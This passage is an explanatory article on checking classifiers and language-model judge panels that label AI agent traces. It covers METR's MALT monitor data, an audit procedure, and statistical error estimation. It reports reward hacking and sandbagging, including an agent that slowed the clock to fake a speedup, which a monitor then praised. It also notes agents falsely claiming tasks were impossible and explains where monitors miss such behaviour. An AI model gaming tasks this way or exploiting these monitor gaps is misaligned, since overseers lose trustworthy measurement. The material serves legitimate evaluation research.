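The estimate was 71% with the other annotator's labels. In 8 of the 10 misses under the first annotator's labels, the agent had repeated the identical call, which the definition of a quiet replacement excludes. Removing those 8 raises the first annotator's estimate from 50% to 83%, so a disagreement over one clause of the definition changed the estimate by 33 points.

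### Reviewed and presumed labels in METR's data

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, released a much larger set of labelled traces in October 2025. It built the set, called MALT, to test monitors for behaviour that undermines evaluations, mainly sandbagging and reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way). MALT has 10,919 runs, divided as follows:

| Group | Runs |
| --- | --- |
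| Reviewed by people, behaviour present | 1,676 |
| Reviewed by people, benign | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

METR estimates from the reviewed runs that 6% of the 8,229 presumed labels are wrong. That is about 490 runs, nearly three times the 171 reviewed runs in which a model showed one of the behaviours unprompted. (Researchers had told the models to misbehave in the other 1,505.) Some of the 490 may involve only mild behaviour, but if someone treated all 8,229 runs as true negatives, a perfect monitor would still flag the 490 and appear to have a 6% false positive rate. METR avoids this by reporting its monitors' results only on the reviewed runs.

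However, the reviewed runs are not a random sample. METR found the unprompted cases of reward hacking through keyword searches, suspiciously high scores and automated classification, and people then confirmed each one. Recall on these cases measures how well a monitor finds behaviour that other methods can also find. For the same reason, METR warns that the share of positives in MALT is not a base rate.

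METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at a false positive rate of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, the monitor would flag 87 of them along with 495 benign runs, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. METR considers a 5% false positive rate manageable in its own evaluations, where people can review the flags.

Monitors also missed cases that were obvious to a reader. One agent that had to make a program faster altered the clock so that time appeared to pass 1,000 times more slowly. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with praise for its "valid algorithmic optimizations". METR learned of failures like these because it had ways of finding reward hacking besides the monitor.

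### An audit procedure

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give general guidance on checking classifiers that label traces. The team includes researchers from METR, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They recommend sampling from every category of label, including cases the classifier did not flag. They also say that the people reading the sampled traces should not know the classifier's labels or what result the researchers expect, and that researchers who check their own classifier should shuffle the cases.

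The number of readers needed depends on the label. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests that one person can settle an objective question, such as whether an agent wrote valid code, while a question such as whether an output was harmful may need several. It isn't always clear in advance whether a label is objective. Dubois and colleagues treated refusals as fairly objective and had one researcher label them, but after looking at the results they had to widen their definition to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible. The label "verified" may also seem objective until a second person reads the traces and disagrees with the first.

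Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question and use a quarter of the data in their example. Reading a random quarter of the unflagged traces and finding no missed cases rules out more than about 10 misses in the whole pool, however large it is. That is reassuring if the classifier found 500 true cases, but if it found only 5, it could still have missed most of them.

Together with the lessons from the other audits, this advice leads to the following procedure:

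1. Define the label by things that a reader can point to in a trace, and split it if it combines an action with a purpose.
2. Confirm that the traces are complete, for example by comparing them with the tool's own log, and show readers the full text.
3. Before anyone reads, draw random samples of flagged and unflagged traces for each model. Treat repeated runs of one problem as a group.
4. Have at least two people label the traces separately, in shuffled order and without the classifier's labels. Let them answer "unclear".
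5. Measure how well the readers agree with each other. If they agree poorly, rewrite the definition and start again with new traces.
6. Send every disagreement to another reader who sees no labels, along with a random share of the cases on which everyone agreed.
7. Estimate precision from the flagged sample and misses from the unflagged one, with confidence intervals. Compute the results twice, counting "unclear" once as yes and once as no.
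8. If the audit leads to a change in the classifier, test the new version on traces that played no part in the change.

The procedure works only if the trace contains the evidence. Wang and Sang changed only the software between a Qwen model and its tools, and the model's score on a set of simple tool-use tasks rose from 0.00 to 0.96. With the original software, the structured record showed no tool calls, so careful readers who saw only that record would all have agreed that the model never tried to use a tool. Missing reasoning causes a similar problem for quiet replacement. If a developer withholds some of a model's reasoning, the model may have noted the calculator's error in text that readers can't see.

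It also assumes that readers judge independently. Hiding the labels prevents readers from copying the classifier or each other, but readers who work from the same truncated text or vague definition can still make the same mistake. Because such mistakes look like agreement, step 6 includes cases that nobody disputed.

Finally, readers must choose the unflagged traces they check at random. If they pick the ones that look suspicious, they may find more misses, but the 3/n limit no longer applies and they can't estimate how many remain.

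## Panels of language models that label text with no answer key

Running several language models over ten thousand traces costs much less than having people read a few hundred. When two models disagree about a trace, at least one must be wrong, so the pattern of disagreement gives some information about their errors. Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to estimate each labeller's error rate from that pattern without an answer key. Their methods rely on an assumption about how the errors are related, which language models often violate.

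### Doctors, skin tests and a missing reference

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated doctors' error rates from medical records in which nobody knew the right entry. In their example, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The method treats each patient's right rating as a latent class, a hidden category that affects what the doctors write. It starts with a guess at the right ratings and estimates each doctor's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

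The method assumes conditional independence. Among patients with the same correct rating, knowing that one doctor made a mistake does not help predict whether another did.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when two tests are enough to estimate error rates without an answer key. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to one, so a single population gives only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the base rate and each test's false positive and false negative rates. A second population with a different base rate adds three numbers but only one unknown, provided that the tests have the same error rates in both populations, so the six numbers can determine all six unknowns.

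Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a laboratory culture, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, although the confirmed cases came from the same study as the sanatorium data and couldn't be used to check the false positive rates. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly fit that description.

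Researchers now use these methods on language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises treating each model as an annotator in Dawid and Skene's method, for instance when kappa between the models is below 0.4. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with two models and one collection of code comments. By Hui and Walter's count, two models and one collection are too few for agreement alone to determine the error rates. The study also used 400 human labels to start the procedure and built in a preference for accurate classifiers, so its estimates must depend heavily on both.

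### Three classifiers and three agreement rates

With three classifiers, the simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that half of all traces are truly positive (Y = +1) and half negative (Y = −1), and that each classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. Classifier i gives the label Lᵢ, also +1 or −1. Define

aᵢ = 2 × accuracy − 1

so that a is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin flip. The product LᵢY is +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is aᵢ.

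Nobody can observe LᵢY without knowing Y. But Y² is always 1, so L₁L₂ = (L₁Y)(L₂Y), and the left side contains only labels. If the classifiers' errors are independent given the truth, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

m₁₂ = a₁a₂

Here m₁₂ is the share of traces on which the first two classifiers agree minus the share on which they disagree. The other two pairs give m₁₃ = a₁a₃ and m₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

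a₁² = m₁₂m₁₃ / m₂₃

Take accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which make the a values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

| Pair | Share of traces on which they agree | m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9, as it should be. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies, 0.8 and 0.7.

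The square root could also be −0.8. Three classifiers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as these three, so an investigator has to assume, as Hui and Walter had to, that the classifiers do better than chance.

Now replace the second classifier with an identical copy of the first. The copies always agree, so m₁₂ = 1. They also agree equally often with the third classifier, so m₁₃ = m₂₃, and these cancel. That leaves a₁² = 1, which means the formula gives both copies an accuracy of 100% whatever their real accuracy is. It also underrates the one independent classifier:

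| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good copies | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Weak third classifier | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Weak copies | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Good third classifier | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The two panels in this table produce identical agreement rates. In the second panel, the formula ranks the best classifier last because two copies of a worse one outvote it.

With three agreement rates and three unknowns, the independence assumption cannot be tested. A fourth classifier allows a test, because independence then requires m₁₂m₃₄, m₁₃m₂₄ and m₁₄m₂₃ to be equal, and they would not be equal if two of the classifiers were copies of each other. Milder dependence may cause little bias. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated medical tests influenced by a common factor, and found that ignoring the dependence usually caused only a small bias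 when the factor's effect was moderate.

### How independent language models are

The dependence among language models is not mild. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the human majority and measured how strongly the models' errors went together. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

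k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

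People disagree about many ChaosNLI pairs, so some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong. The independence assumption still fails, because the models gave the same non-reference answer far more often than the pairs' difficulty could explain. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

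Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that a method that assumes judges vote independently can have an error rate that stays above zero however many judges are added. In their example, every judge does better than chance, but large numbers of judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and the method counts each of their votes as separate evidence. Their alternative also estimates which judges tend to vote together, and it beat the older methods on three real data sets.

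### Asking one model ten times

Many researchers query a single model repeatedly and take a majority vote. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models to find out how much the repetition adds. The models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference. People had already labelled the answers, so the researchers could check their estimates.

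The standard latent class model treats a language model's ten judgments of one answer as independent, given whether the answer is correct. Each judgment is a "yes" with one probability for all correct answers and another for all incorrect ones, so the number of yeses follows a binomial distribution. But a language model that misreads an answer once tends to misread it every time. Zhang and Martinez therefore give each answer its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's mean is the language model's recall if the answer is correct and its false positive rate if it isn't. One extra parameter, ρ, is the correlation between two judgments of the same answer. When ρ = 0, their model is the same as the standard one.

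Kohli's formula applies here too, with ρ in place of φ. For Qwen3-32B with the standard prompt, ρ was 0.717 on the easier set of answers, so ten judgments were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.717), or 1.34, independent ones. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.37. Across all models and prompts on that set, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Each combination of model, prompt and set of answers gave one test of the two latent class models, 42 in all. The table counts how often their 95% intervals contained the value calculated from the human labels:

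| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, easier set | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| False positive rate, harder set | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Base rate, both sets | 24 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Average width of the interval for the false positive rate, easier set | 0.043 | 0.526 |

The binomial model fails in the same way as the three-classifier formula does when applied to copies. Most answers got nearly all yeses or nearly all noes, and the model treated this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 tests.

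The beta-binomial model does better mainly because its intervals are wide enough to reflect how little can be learned from the judgments. But an interval that covers half of all possible false positive rates is too wide to support most decisions. The model also needs at least five judgments per answer to separate correlation from accuracy reliably, and even that may not be enough. In simulations with ten judgments, a correlation of 0.75 and a true total error rate of 0.25, its estimates were too low by 0.10 on average. Correlations that high were common in the real data.

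How well either model can sort individual answers depends on recall + specificity − 1, which Zhang and Martinez call the acceptance gap. (In the three-classifier example, it equals a.) When the gap was above 0.8, the beta-binomial model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.963. When it was below 0.2, the average was 0.484, slightly worse than chance. In seven tests, all without the reference answer, the judge accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. The model assumes this never happens, so it ranked the answers backwards.

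### A range instead of a single estimate

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) allows the models' errors to be related in any way. Without further information, any base rate from 0 to 1 could have produced the labels. The models might respond to positive and negative texts in exactly the same way, and their labels would then look the same whatever the base rate was. Assuming that the models answer yes at least as often on positive texts as on negative ones does not narrow this range, because the two rates could still be equal.

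The range narrows once somebody can vouch for a minimum recall, a, and a minimum specificity, b. Let w be the share of texts that a classifier flags and θ the base rate. Flags come from both kinds of text:

w = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The true positives alone make up at least θa of all texts, so w ≥ θa. At the other extreme, the classifier flags every positive and at most a share 1 − b of the negatives, so w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging the two inequalities gives

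(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had labelled toxic or not. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them as toxic, with a recall of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. The lower limit on the share of toxic responses is (0.562 + 0.871 − 1) / 0.871 = 0.497, and the upper limit is 0.562 / 0.795 = 0.707. The experts labelled a share of 0.650 toxic. Replacing the measured recall and specificity with cautious lower estimates, 0.755 and 0.823, widens the range to between 0.468 and 0.744.

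Two weaker models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow the range. They widened it when the researchers kept only the number of yes votes for each response and not which model cast them. The range before the cautious adjustment was then 0.348 to 0.731, because votes from good and poor classifiers counted the same.

The method no longer needs independence, but the minimums must still hold on the texts in question. Suppose GPT-4's recall falls to 0.60 on a new collection, while its specificity and the base rate of 0.650 stay the same. It would flag 43.5% of the texts, and the cautious minimums would give a range of 0.313 to 0.576 for the base rate. That range excludes the true value, and no one could detect the error from GPT-4's labels.

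### Correcting the count with a few trusted labels

A more direct approach is to have people label a random sample of the very texts whose base rate is in question. Prediction-powered inference takes the share that the classifier flags in the whole collection and corrects it by the classifier's average error in the sample:

estimate = share flagged overall + (share truly positive in sample − share flagged in sample)

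Suppose a classifier flags 30% of 10,000 traces. People label a random sample of 200 from the 10,000 and find 40 positives, or 20%. The classifier flagged 58 of the same 200, or 29%, with 22 false positives and 4 misses. The estimated share of positives among all 10,000 traces is 30% + (20% − 29%) = 21%.

This correction works with a single classifier and needs no assumption about how its errors arise. If the classifier responds only to a shortcut, the correction is still right on average, but the margin of error grows. Here the 95% margin is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the human labels alone. The classifier's 10,000 labels therefore improved precision about as much as another 63 human labels would have. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than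 half.

An alternative is to estimate the classifier's recall and specificity from the sample and solve the equation for w, which gives

θ = (w + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With GPT-4's figures, this is 0.433 / 0.666 = 0.650, which matches the experts' number exactly, but only because both rates came from the same 1,000 responses. With a small sample, the rates are uncertain and the estimate can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the base rate and both error rates together, and keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treats the judge's confident and unsure labels separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

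Trusted labels correct a count much better than they correct individual flags. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the right label for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated base rate fell from 0.122 to 0.027 in the tests with a positive acceptance gap. This overstates the gain, because they chose the labelled answers to have nearly the right share of positives. The ranking of the remaining answers did not improve. If a judge responds almost identically to a correct and an incorrect answer, labels on other answers can't be used to distinguish them.

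### A hidden category without a name

Suppose the three classifiers in the worked example are meant to detect whether an agent checked its result, but all of them instead detect the phrase "double-check". They detect the phrase with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors in detecting it are independent. The phrase occurs in half of the traces, and in 60% of all traces its presence or absence matches whether the agent checked.

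The agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, so the formula returns the same accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These are correct for detecting the phrase. For detecting a real check, each value of *a* (twice the accuracy minus 1) must be multiplied by 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which gives accuracies of 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. A fourth classifier that responds to the phrase would also pass the test for independence, because the errors are independent once we know whether the phrase is present.

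A latent class is the grouping that best explains the pattern of agreement, and the investigator names it. The beta-binomial model has the same limit, since one model's repeated judgments can all depend on the same phrase. A panel of different models also has this limit if they learned the same association from similar training text. Adding a classifier that works differently, such as a probe on the agent's activations, makes it less likely that all the classifiers share a shortcut. However, a probe can also learn to detect a phrase.

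There may also be no single category to find. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that when people legitimately disagreed about whether content was unsafe, Dawid and Skene's method treated their disagreement as incompetence. Young's classifiers would pose the same problem because they applied different definitions of admitting a hint. The method would assume that each trace had one right answer and count differences in definition as errors.

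Chen and colleagues' range and the corrections based on a random sample avoid this problem only if the trusted labels record the behaviour itself. Expert readers' labels come reasonably close to doing so for toxicity, but readers of the traces cannot reliably supply such labels for "verified" and "deceptive". A correction based on their labels estimates how often those readers would apply the label, and its margin of error does not account for any mistakes they share with the classifier.
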